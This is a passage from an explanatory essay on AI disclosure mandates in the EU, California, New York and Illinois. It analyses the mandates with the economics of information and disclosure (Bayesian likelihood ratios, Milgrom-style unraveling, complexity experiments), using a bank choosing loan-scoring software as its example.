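# When mandatory disclosure about AI systems informs buyers and when it becomes boilerplate

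## What the rules make AI sellers disclose, and to whom

Mandatory disclosure lets a product stay on the market but requires its seller to state certain facts about it. Governments have long applied it to packaged food, company shares, consumer loans and the handling of personal data. Since 2024 the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have extended it to artificial intelligence. Their laws require developers, the firms that build AI models and systems ("providers" in EU law), to publish or hand over facts about training data, testing and risk. Each of these duties is a disclosure mandate, and each fact it covers, such as the source of the training data or an error rate, is a disclosed item. One reason legislators give for the mandates is that they help deployers, the organisations that buy or adopt an AI system for their own work, choose between products.

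A regional bank choosing between two vendors of loan-scoring software can read the price and the contract, watch a demonstration and run both products on its own old files. It cannot see what data each developer used to train its model, which tests the developer ran before the sale, which groups of borrowers those tests covered, or what went badly in them. The old files fill only part of this gap. They contain no repayment history for people the bank turned down, and few cases of the kinds of borrower it has rarely served, whom a scoring model is most likely to misjudge. Loans also take years to go bad, so the bank may learn of a fault long after it has signed.

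### When a statement is boilerplate

A vendor's document helps the bank only where a vendor with a worse product would have written something else. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability that a developer makes a statement if its product is good, divided by the probability that it makes the same statement if its product is bad:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | good product) ÷ P(statement | bad product)

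By Bayes' rule, the odds that the product is good after reading the statement equal the odds before reading it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose the bank initially thinks a product has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, or odds of 4 to 1. The vendor states in its brochure that it tests its models rigorously and takes fairness seriously. Nearly every vendor would print that, whether or not its product was sound, so the ratio is 1, which makes the statement boilerplate, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

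Suppose the vendor publishes an outside laboratory's finding that the error rate is under 2 per cent in every age group. Suppose also that 90 per cent of vendors with sound products could publish such a finding, as could 30 per cent of vendors with faulty ones, because the laboratory sometimes misses the fault. The ratio is 3, which triples the odds to 12 to 1, so the bank should put the chance of a sound product at about 92 per cent. If the vendor instead publishes no such finding, the ratio is 10 per cent over 70 per cent, or one seventh, which lowers the chance of a sound product to about 36 per cent.

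By this definition, boilerplate can be long, technical and entirely true. An admitted weakness has a ratio well below 1, and it may be the most useful statement in the document for a buyer.

How informative a disclosure is depends on the question the reader wants answered. If a developer lists a certain collection of pirated novels among its training data, a bank considering the developer's software learns almost nothing about whether it misjudges borrowers, so the disclosure is boilerplate to the bank. But it is strong evidence for a novelist who wants to know whether the developer copied her book.

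### What a fact is worth to the buyer

A statement can change the bank's beliefs without benefiting it, because the bank gains only when it decides differently. Economists define the value of information as the expected gain from being able to change a decision after learning a fact. Suppose vendor A's product is worth 100 to the bank if it is sound and 40 if it has a hidden fault, and the chance of a fault is 0.2. Vendor B's plainer product is worth 80 for certain.

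- Without the fact, A is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 on average. That beats 80, so the bank buys A and expects 88.
- With the fact, the bank buys A when A is sound and B when A is faulty, and expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96.

The fact is worth the difference, 8, so the bank should spend no more than that on finding, reading and checking it. The whole gain comes from the one case in five where the bank switches to B.

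Disclosures seldom reveal a fault outright, so this calculation uses the laboratory's finding instead of certainty. With probability 0.78, the vendor publishes the finding and the bank buys A. With probability 0.22, the vendor publishes nothing. A then has a 64 per cent chance of a fault and is worth only about 62, so the bank buys B. The bank's expected value is now 92, and the finding is worth 4, half as much as perfect knowledge.

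A remains the better purchase as long as the chance of a fault stays below one third. Suppose 90 per cent of sound vendors and 85 per cent of faulty vendors could publish a weaker finding. This finding is not quite boilerplate, because a vendor's silence would raise the chance of a fault from 20 to 27 per cent. But 27 per cent is still below one third, so the bank buys A either way and the finding is worth 0. A statement that every vendor publishes is also worth 0, because the bank learns nothing from it.

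### The main mandates

As of early December 2026 the principal laws are these.

| Mandate | What the developer discloses | Recipient | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use: purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
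| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | Technical documentation, including test results | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Description of the model, its limits, its inputs and its data | Firms that build the model into their own systems | As above | As above |
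| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Summary of training content | The public | As above | As above |
| California AB 2013 | Twelve topics on training data | The public | 1 January 2026 | None in the act |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports | The public; state authorities | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports | The public; state authorities | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
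| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report, safety framework, audit report, incident reports | The public; state authorities | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Narrower mandates each cover a single field. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Since January 2025, US certification rules have required disclosure of 31 facts, called source attributes, about predictive tools in health record software.

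The rules differ in who receives the disclosures as well as in what must be disclosed. Some are meant to help buyers choose, while others are meant to let regulators inspect, authors sue or the public keep watch. Rules of the second kind may work well even if a buyer such as the bank gets nothing from them.

### Rules written for buyers

Article 13 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest of all the mandates to what the bank wants. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and policing, and AI in products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Legislators wrote Article 13 with purchasing in mind. According to *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the act's explanatory preamble, the information should help deployers choose the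 right system given their legal obligations.

Developers must supply each such system with instructions for use. As the European Commission's *Article 13* sets out, the instructions must state:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy that the developer tested and that a deployer can expect, with the metrics, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may change it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances of use or misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
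- "when appropriate", performance on the specific groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system, and information about the training and testing data;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance;
- where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

An accuracy figure can be strong evidence of a system's quality, with a likelihood ratio far from 1, because a developer with a worse system cannot honestly report the same figure. A description of human oversight measures is much easier to copy. Article 13 is weakest on group performance and comparable metrics, which are also the weakest parts of the bank's own files. It requires developers to report performance on particular groups only "when appropriate", and it does not itself set a common metric, so two vendors of loan software may report accuracy in ways the bank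 cannot compare.

Deployers cannot yet demand these instructions. Article 13 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products, according to *Article 113* on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason given in the preamble is that the technical standards developers need to comply were late. Under the amended act, most systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt unless the developer later changes their design significantly, although developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that buys loan software in 2026 may therefore use it for years without a right to Article 13 instructions. Once the duty applies, developers who breach it face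 fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (for most firms, whichever is higher), according to *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Article 53 instead covers general-purpose models, which are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that many firms use to build their own systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the 2026 changes did not defer the duties on these models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must give documentation to firms that intend to integrate the model into their systems, so that these firms have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Developers of free and open-source models do not owe this documentation unless the model poses what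 the act calls systemic risk.

The buyer who receives this information is the loan-software vendor, not the bank. The minimum content, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is mostly specifications. The vendor learns the tasks the model is for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and provenance of the data. The vendor can use these facts to judge whether the model will fit its needs. For example, a firm that needs to feed in long contracts has to know the maximum input size. The facts are much less useful for telling a reliable model from an unreliable one, and the list includes no test results. The general duty to convey capabilities and limitations could require a developer to add some, but Annex XII does not specify which.

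California's AB 2013, in full the Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, has the plainest consumer purpose of any of these laws. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) cites the legislature's own floor analysis, which gives the aim as letting consumers compare competing systems and judge how much confidence to place in them. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* contains the operative rule: by 1 January 2026, and before each later release or substantial modification, the developer must post documentation on its website for any generative system released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, free or paid. (Generative systems are those that produce text, images and the like, so a conventional credit-scoring model falls outside the act.) The documentation must include a high-level summary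 of the datasets that covers twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which a range will do;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or are wholly in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
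7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. any cleaning, processing or other modification, and its purpose;
10. the period over which someone collected the data;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used or uses synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated.

How much a buyer could learn from this depends on how detailed the developer's answers are. The answer to the fifth topic is probably "yes" for almost any large model trained on the web, so its ratio is close to 1 for most purchases. The collection period could matter more, for example to a firm that needs current tax law. Conventus Law notes that the act doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, so the text gives a developer no reason to prefer a revealing answer to a vague one.

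Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe a "specification gap" between the goals legislators set for data disclosure and the facts that would achieve them. They sort disclosures into two levels: descriptions of the data, and access to the data itself. Access can mean the right to ask whether a given document is in the training set, a sample, or the whole set. AB 2013 and the EU summary rule require only descriptions. From a description, a person can learn whether a developer trained on personal information at all, but cannot confirm whether the developer used their own records. Shen and colleagues add that outsiders can hardly check even the descriptions, because a model may have learned from a text without ever reproducing it. Buyer choice is only one of several goals the paper considers, but the difficulty of checking affects it directly,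 because a statement's ratio moves towards 1 as it becomes easier for a developer with a bad product to make the same statement without being caught.

### Rules written for regulators, rights holders and the public

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act covers the test results that Annex XII leaves out. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing process and evaluation results, and to supply this documentation on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI supervision. These bodies must keep it confidential. The Commission can also prescribe measurement methods to make parts of the documentation "comparable and verifiable". Buyers would like the same for the information they receive, but this power applies to the documentation kept for regulators, mainly its entries on computing power and energy use.

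A regulator can act on such a file in ways a buyer cannot. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risk, issue fines, and make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with developers and use these powers only if needed. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the AI Office finds a serious fault in the documentation and has the developer fix it, the bank benefits even if it never read the documentation.

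The public summary of training content is mainly for people whose work or data went into the model. Under *Recital 107* on ai-act-law.eu, it should help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. To protect trade secrets, the summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed. It might name the main databases and archives and describe the other sources in prose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office should monitor whether a developer has met the duty, but without checking the training data work by work. A publisher that finds its archive in the summary has grounds to write to the developer. A deployer gets some help from the summary only if it fears being drawn into such a dispute or cares where its suppliers get their data.

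SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 concern catastrophic risk rather than individual purchases. They apply to "frontier" developers, those at the leading edge of the technology. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A scoring tool that wrongly refuses a tenth of a bank's applicants would fall far short of this definition.

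California acted first, with SB 53. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the act requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The legislature's statement of intent, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls for more transparency but adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The legislature softened the bill before passing it. The California State Assembly records that amendments limited the framework requirement to large developers, required a lighter report from developers with under $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison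 Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

Similar rules take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The Illinois text shows most clearly which facts go to which reader. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The basic report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A buyer could find nearly all of this in the sales material. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took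 part, in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The results could inform a buyer, because a developer with a more dangerous model would have to report something different or lie, and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They would seldom change which loan software a bank buys, but they might affect the decision of a water utility about to give an AI agent access to its control systems.

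Other Illinois disclosures do not reach buyers. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. The same exemption covers those reports, though from 2029 the agency will publish anonymised totals.

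From 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's disclosure and framework duties and how well its internal controls work. A clean report is therefore evidence that the developer follows its published procedures, but only indirect evidence about the model. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but can't be fined under that clause.

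## Why sellers might reveal quality without being forced

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently argued that buyers take silence as a sign of low quality, so every seller except the worst does better by revealing what it knows. Economists call this argument unraveling. Legislators who pass a disclosure mandate usually assume that sellers would otherwise keep the facts to themselves, and unraveling gives a reason to doubt this.

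Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the field, report that unraveling often fails in practice. Restaurants, for example, seldom displayed their hygiene reports until the law required it. If unraveling worked everywhere, mandates would be a waste of money, because buyers would already have the information. A mandate can overcome some reasons for silence but not others, so it matters why unraveling fails.

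### From the best seller down

Suppose many vendors sell loan-scoring software, and the quality of their products is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each vendor knows its own product's quality and can either publish a certificate showing the exact figure, at no cost, or publish nothing. Vendors cannot forge certificates. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, so a product with a certified quality of 0.7 sells for 0.7.

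If no vendor published, every product would sell for the average, 0.5. The vendor with a quality of 1 could earn twice as much by publishing, so it publishes, and so do the vendors just below it. This lowers the average quality of the silent group. Once the top tenth have published, the remaining products range from 0 to 0.9 and sell for 0.45. The next best vendors now have a stronger reason to publish than before, and when they do, the price of a silent vendor's product falls again. By the time only vendors below 0.2 are silent, their products sell for 0.1, and those between 0.1 and 0.2 would earn more by publishing.

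Suppose all vendors with quality below some threshold t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so buyers pay them t/2. A vendor with quality t must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it t, and staying silent, which earns it t/2. These are equal only when t = 0, so every vendor except the very worst gains by publishing.

Milgrom's proof holds even when quality is unevenly distributed. No seller can get less than its product is worth, because it could always reveal everything and get full value. Buyers who understand how sellers behave pay exactly what the products are worth on average across all products. If one seller got more than its product was worth, another would have to get less, which is impossible. Every product therefore sells for what it is worth, as if all the sellers had revealed everything.

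Sellers in Milgrom's model may also be vague, as long as they are truthful. A vendor might say its error rate is "under 10 per cent" instead of giving the exact figure. Buyers then conclude that the rate is only just under 10 per cent, because a vendor with a rate of 3 per cent would have said so. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and because of it sellers gain nothing by being vague.

### What the argument assumes

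Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, which also requires that sellers can prove what they disclose. Five conditions matter most for AI:

- revealing the fact costs the seller nothing;
- the fact is verifiable information, meaning that the buyer or a third party can check it, so the seller can withhold it but not falsify it;
- buyers know that the seller has the fact;
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence;
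- buyers agree on which products are better.

Without verification there is no unraveling. If vendors could forge certificates, they would all publish a quality of 1. The certificate would then be boilerplate, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and every product would sell for 0.5. Milgrom mentions that a product demonstration or a law against false advertising can make a fact verifiable.

Two other assumptions on Dranove and Jin's list concern the market as a whole. One is that sellers do not react strategically to each other. They cite work in which two rivals both stay silent, even though disclosure is free, because buyers who could see the difference between them would push them into a price war. The other is that buyers already know how quality varies across the market. Smokers did not know this about cigarettes, so a company that advertised a less harmful one would have taught them that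 all cigarettes were harmful and lost sales along with everyone else. A software vendor that advertises a smaller bias against young borrowers may run the same risk if the bank had never thought about bias.

### How far down disclosure goes

When one of the remaining assumptions fails, unraveling usually stops partway. The vendors above a certain quality publish and those below it stay silent.

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) each studied sellers who bear a cost, c, when they disclose. This may be a laboratory's fee or, in Verrecchia's model, the harm from letting competitors see the information. A vendor at the threshold quality t now earns t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. Setting these equal gives t = 2c. If c is 0.1, vendors with a quality below 0.2 stay silent and their products sell for 0.1. A vendor with a quality of 0.15 would earn only 0.05 after the cost of disclosure,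 so it stays silent. Dranove and Jin see a similar pattern among American hospitals, where highly ranked ones often advertise their rankings and average ones do not mention theirs.

Milgrom's basic model also requires that buyers can detect withholding. In effect, a seller can prove the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) dropped this requirement. Suppose each vendor has tested its product with probability p, buyers cannot tell which vendors have done so, and a vendor that has not tested cannot prove it. The silent group now contains all the untested vendors, whose average quality is 0.5, and the tested vendors with results below t. Buyers pay the average for this mixed group:

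price of silence = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A tested vendor at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when this price equals t. If p is 0.5, t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 71 per cent of vendors are then silent, 50 per cent because they have no result and 21 per cent because they have a poor one. The untested vendors make it easier for the others to hide poor results, since a buyer who assumes that a silent vendor did not test will usually be right.

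Some buyers may not draw any conclusion from silence. Suppose a share n of all buyers assume that a silent vendor's product is of average quality, 0.5, while the rest correctly expect t/2, where t is the quality below which vendors stay silent. If the price is the weighted average of these beliefs, n/2 + (1 − n)t/2, then t = n/(1 + n). When half the buyers assume average quality, the bottom third of vendors stay silent.

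| What goes wrong | Threshold below which sellers stay silent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs c | 2c | 0.1 if c = 0.05; 0.2 if c = 0.1; 1 if c = 0.5 |
| The seller is informed only with probability p | (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p | 0.24 if p = 0.9; 0.41 if p = 0.5; 0.49 if p = 0.1 |
| A share n of buyers take silence for average quality | n ÷ (1 + n) | 0.09 if n = 0.1; 0.33 if n = 0.5; 0.47 if n = 0.9 |

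The obstacles can also combine. With a cost of c = 0.1 and half the buyers naive (n = 0.5), the threshold is (n + 2c)/(1 + n), or about 0.47. It would be 0.2 with the cost alone and 0.33 with the naive buyers alone.

In these models, if publishing is free, a vendor with an above-average product gains by publishing its quality, however many sellers are uninformed or buyers naive. This is because a product whose vendor stays silent sells for at most 0.5, the value of an average product. A publishing cost can keep even the best vendor silent once it reaches half the difference in value between the best product and the worst. So if a seller with a good product says nothing about its quality, buyers' naivety is probably not the whole explanation.

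Disagreement among buyers can also keep good sellers from disclosing quality. Suppose x is the share of copyrighted books in a model's training data. Half the buyers want a well-read model and value it at x. The other half fear lawsuits and value it at 1 − x. If the price follows the average valuation, it is always 0.5, because x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5. No developer gains by revealing x, so even a tiny disclosure cost keeps them all from doing it, and buyers can infer nothing about x from the lack of disclosure. Yet each buyer would like to know x to pick the model that suits it. A developer that could sell to just one group would have more reason to reveal x.

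Hotz and Xiao study markets where products differ both in quality and in a feature on which buyers' tastes vary, such as location. More information can make buyers more sensitive to price and so force sellers to compete harder. High-quality sellers may then prefer not to disclose their quality, even when disclosure is free.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

The share of naive buyers is hard to observe in a real market, where a seller may stay silent for several reasons. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, removed the other reasons in a laboratory experiment. One participant, the sender, saw a secret number and decided whether to show it to another, the receiver, who then guessed it. The sender could not lie. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver for a more accurate one. Since disclosure was free and all senders knew their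 numbers, unraveling should have been complete.

Senders in the experiment instead showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the hidden numbers, so withholding them made sense. Senders moved towards full disclosure only when participants received feedback after every round. A bank that buys loan software doesn't get such regular feedback. It makes few such purchases, and by the time the loans go bad, it may no longer connect them with something the vendor left out.

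In a related experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, required senders to report a secret number truthfully, with no option to stay silent, but let them choose how complicated to make the report. The 294 participants, all aged 25 or under, played 30 rounds, with the roles of sender and receiver assigned at random. The secret number was between 1 and 10. The sender picked a report length from 1 to 20, and a computer generated that many whole numbers, each between −10 and 10, that added up to the secret number. If the secret number was 7, a report of length 1 was "7", while a report of length 20 was a table of twenty positive and negative numbers adding up to 7. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Both participants then learned the secret number, the report length and the guess.

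The logic of unraveling also implies that if receivers treat a long report as a bad sign, every sender with a number above 1 should want a short one. But the average length was 9.7, and senders chose reports of five numbers or fewer less than half the time. More than 72 per cent of senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 chose a length of at least 15, and most of those chose the maximum of 20. More than 72 per cent of senders with a 9 or 10 chose a length of five or less. Senders with middling numbers used long reports about a third of the time.

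Receivers guessed 1.18 too high on average when the secret number was 1 and 0.94 too high when it was 2, and only about 0.4 too low when it was 9 or 10. Part of this pattern is mechanical, because any wrong guess about a 1 is too high. But receivers also guessed too high when long reports hid mid-range numbers. In the statistical model that Jin and colleagues fitted, random arithmetic mistakes by otherwise rational players did not explain those high guesses.

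Senders gained from making their reports complex. By the paper's measure of expected earnings, a sender with a 2 earned 71 per cent more than if all reports had been simple and receivers had believed them. Receivers earned 30 to 33 per cent less. Feedback after every round had helped to overcome silence, but it did not end the use of complex reports. Receivers made smaller mistakes as the rounds went on, yet in the last ten rounds senders with numbers of 5 or below still chose an average length above 10.

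Most receivers knew that a long report was a bad sign, and even overestimated how bad, but did not act on it, so their mistakes did not come mainly from ignorance of the senders' motives. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5, while the true figure was 3.6 and participants had guessed 4.2 during play. Only 12.6 per cent gave an answer above the true figure. By contrast, 33.8 per cent of those who took an arithmetic test overestimated their own score. A receiver who hurriedly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because a sender with a 7 would probably have chosen a short report, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum and guesses 7.

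A bank can have an analyst spend a week on the job, which should prevent many such errors. But a vendor's technical documentation is much harder to work through than a column of numbers, and Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more overconfident on harder tasks.

Long reports in the experiment contained no more information than short ones, but long company documents often do. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, note that managers use complex disclosures to hide information in some cases and to convey more of it in others. They find that complexity does not rise or fall steadily with a firm's performance. The bank therefore can't treat a 200-page report as bad news merely because it is long, which makes it easier for a seller to hide poor quality in one.

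### When few buyers understand the disclosure

Some buyers of technical products cannot understand a disclosure, however carefully they read it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) shows that sellers may not disclose voluntarily if the share of customers who understand a disclosure is too low. In that case, a mandate benefits the customers who understand, makes no difference to the rest, and harms the seller.

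As a simplified example, take vendor A again, whose product is worth 100 if sound and 40 if faulty, with a 0.2 chance of a fault. Suppose A has no competitor, must charge every customer the same price, and has many customers, only 20 per cent of whom can understand a test report. If A publishes nothing, each customer will pay the average value, 88.

Suppose the product is sound. If A published the test report, customers who understood it would pay up to 100, but the rest would still pay no more than 88. If A raised its price to 100, it would keep only a fifth of its customers and earn 20 per potential customer instead of 88. If it kept the price at 88, it would earn nothing extra from the report. A therefore has no reason to publish, even if publishing is free. Publishing would raise A's revenue only if more than 88 per cent of customers understood the report.

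If the law forces A to publish, the price stays at 88. The customers who understand the report buy when the product is sound, gaining 12 each, and refuse when it is faulty and worth only 40. On average they are better off by 9.6. The others still pay 88 for a product that is worth 88 on average. A loses a fifth of its sales whenever its product is faulty. In this example the mandate protects only the customers who can read the report. Lawyers often hope that an informed minority of buyers who read terms will discipline the seller on everyone's behalf, but that would require enough of them to make A fix the product or cut its price.

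Fishman and Hagerty conclude that we should expect mandates mostly in markets where product information is hard to understand. AI is such a market, but the difficulty of the information also limits how many buyers a mandate will help. It may help a large bank with its own modelling team, but probably not a credit union that relies on the vendor's salesperson.

### Why developers publish test scores but not training data

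Developers of general-purpose models announce capability scores, such as results on mathematics or coding tests, with nearly every launch, without buyers having to demand them. Most of the conditions for unraveling hold. The developer has usually run the tests already, so publishing the results takes almost no extra work. Outsiders can run many of the same tests on the released model, which makes exaggeration risky. Buyers know that any serious developer has the scores, and they agree that higher is better. If a developer leaves out a well-known test that all its rivals report, buyers have good reason to suspect a poor result.

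There are too many tests for this to work completely. Milgrom also analysed a seller with many facts and a buyer who can take in only a few. In equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a model scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on four comparable tests and the buyer has time for two, the developer reports the 0.9 and the 0.8. A sceptical buyer correctly concludes that the other two scores are no higher than 0.8, but cannot distinguish this model from one that scored 0.7 on both of those other tests. Buyers therefore learn most about a model's best results from voluntary disclosure, while a bank often needs to know about its worst results.

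Training data meets few of the conditions for voluntary disclosure. If a developer described a good selection of data, competitors could copy it, which is the kind of cost Verrecchia had in mind. EU legislators accepted this point when they wrote that public summaries of training content should avoid technical detail to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can seldom check a description, as Shen and colleagues argued, so a developer with carefully chosen data gets little credit for saying so. A developer that gathered much of its data from the web may also not know everything it contains, which makes silence easier to excuse.

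A developer that licensed every book in its training set risks little by publishing the list, while one that copied pirated books invites a lawsuit. Developers with licensed data therefore have some reason to advertise it, and buyers could take silence as a sign of unlicensed material. But buyers could not tell a silent developer with a handful of doubtful files from one with millions, because neither would volunteer the number.

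Buyers also want different things from training data. One wants broad coverage, another wants no copyrighted text, and a third cares only whether the data include recent tax law. So for most facts about training data, there is no best developer to disclose first and start the unraveling. Cost and disagreement among buyers can keep even developers with better-than-average data from disclosing, so buyers can infer much less about quality from silence about training data than from silence about a well-known test.

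The bank's main worry, errors on particular groups of borrowers, falls between these cases. Buyers agree that fewer errors are better. But measuring them requires records of how such borrowers repaid, which many vendors may lack, and the bank cannot tell whether a vendor ran the test. This is close to Dye's model, in which a vendor with a poor result can pass for one that never tested. Dranove and Jin mention that even a vendor with a good result may withhold it to keep buyers from expecting the same disclosure next year, when the result could be worse.

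### What a mandate can repair

The case for a mandate is clearest when some buyers are naive. In the example where half the buyers are naive, silent vendors sell their products for one third, twice the one sixth they are worth on average. A law ends this overpayment if it makes those vendors publish a figure that everyone understands.

A mandate does less good when cost is the only reason for silence. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, buyers pay 0.1 for silent vendors' products, which is what those products are worth on average. Forcing the bottom fifth of vendors to buy certificates makes each of them spend another 0.1 and corrects prices only within that group. Jovanovic concluded that a mandate is socially excessive here. Celik (2013), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, finds that this conclusion often holds when buyers purchase less as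 the price rises, but he identifies exceptions, including markets where some products are so poor that nobody would want them at any price. For example, a bank would not want loan software that predicts worse than its existing method, and disclosure that stops the bank from adopting it may well be worth the cost.

A stronger justification for a mandate is that buyers disagree about what matters. A mandate can bring out a fact that is very important to some buyers even though no developer gains by revealing it. California requires developers to cover twelve topics on their training data, which could help a buyer who needs a system trained on recent tax law, provided the developer answers precisely.

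If vendors have a duty to publish their test results, a vendor that never measured its errors on young borrowers can comply by reporting that it has no figure. Even that helps the bank, which can then tell a vendor that did not test from one that is hiding something. But the duty may also make vendors less willing to test.

A mandate also doesn't ensure that sellers tell the truth unless they expect someone to catch and punish false statements. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022), the usefulness of disclosure rules depends largely on how well regulators enforce them, and strong enforcement makes companies themselves more supportive of mandatory disclosure. By this standard, California's training data law is weak because it has no compliance mechanism of its own. The Illinois law is stronger on catastrophic risk because it bans materially false statements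 and will require audits from 2028.

In the complexity experiment, enforcement was perfect and no sender could lie or leave anything out, yet senders with bad news still gained by making it hard to read. A rule that allowed only reports of length 1 would have prevented this. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a rule that fixes the test, the metric and the place in the document where the result must appear. Article 13 of the AI Act does not itself go that far, so a vendor still has some freedom to choose a flattering or confusing metric.

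Requiring sellers to disclose a fixed metric can also distort their behavior. Dranove and Jin review research in which sellers improved the quality they had to disclose and cut back on quality they did not have to disclose. They also cite evidence that hospital report cards led doctors and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, a loan-software vendor that had to publish one overall error rate could lower it by declining to score the borrowers who are hardest to judge.

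## How a duty to publish test results affects testing

A vendor can publish a test result only if it has run the test. Most disclosure mandates apply to facts the vendor already has, and economists have found that such mandates can lead vendors to investigate less.

### Why a vendor may prefer not to know

Suppose a loan-scoring product is worth either 100 or 40 to a bank, with equal probability, and the vendor does not know which. The vendor could find out by running a test that costs 10. Banks pay what they expect the product to be worth.

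If the law makes the vendor publish any result it has, a tested product sells for 100 half the time and 40 the other half. That averages 70, or 60 after the cost of the test. If the vendor publishes nothing, buyers know it has not tested, because it would have had to publish any result. They therefore pay the average value, 70. The vendor does not test, because it earns 10 more that way.

Now suppose that publication is voluntary and buyers assume a silent vendor is hiding a bad result. A vendor that tests still earns 60 on average, since it publishes a good result and sells for 100, or hides a bad one and sells for 40. A vendor that does not test now earns only 40, so vendors choose to test.

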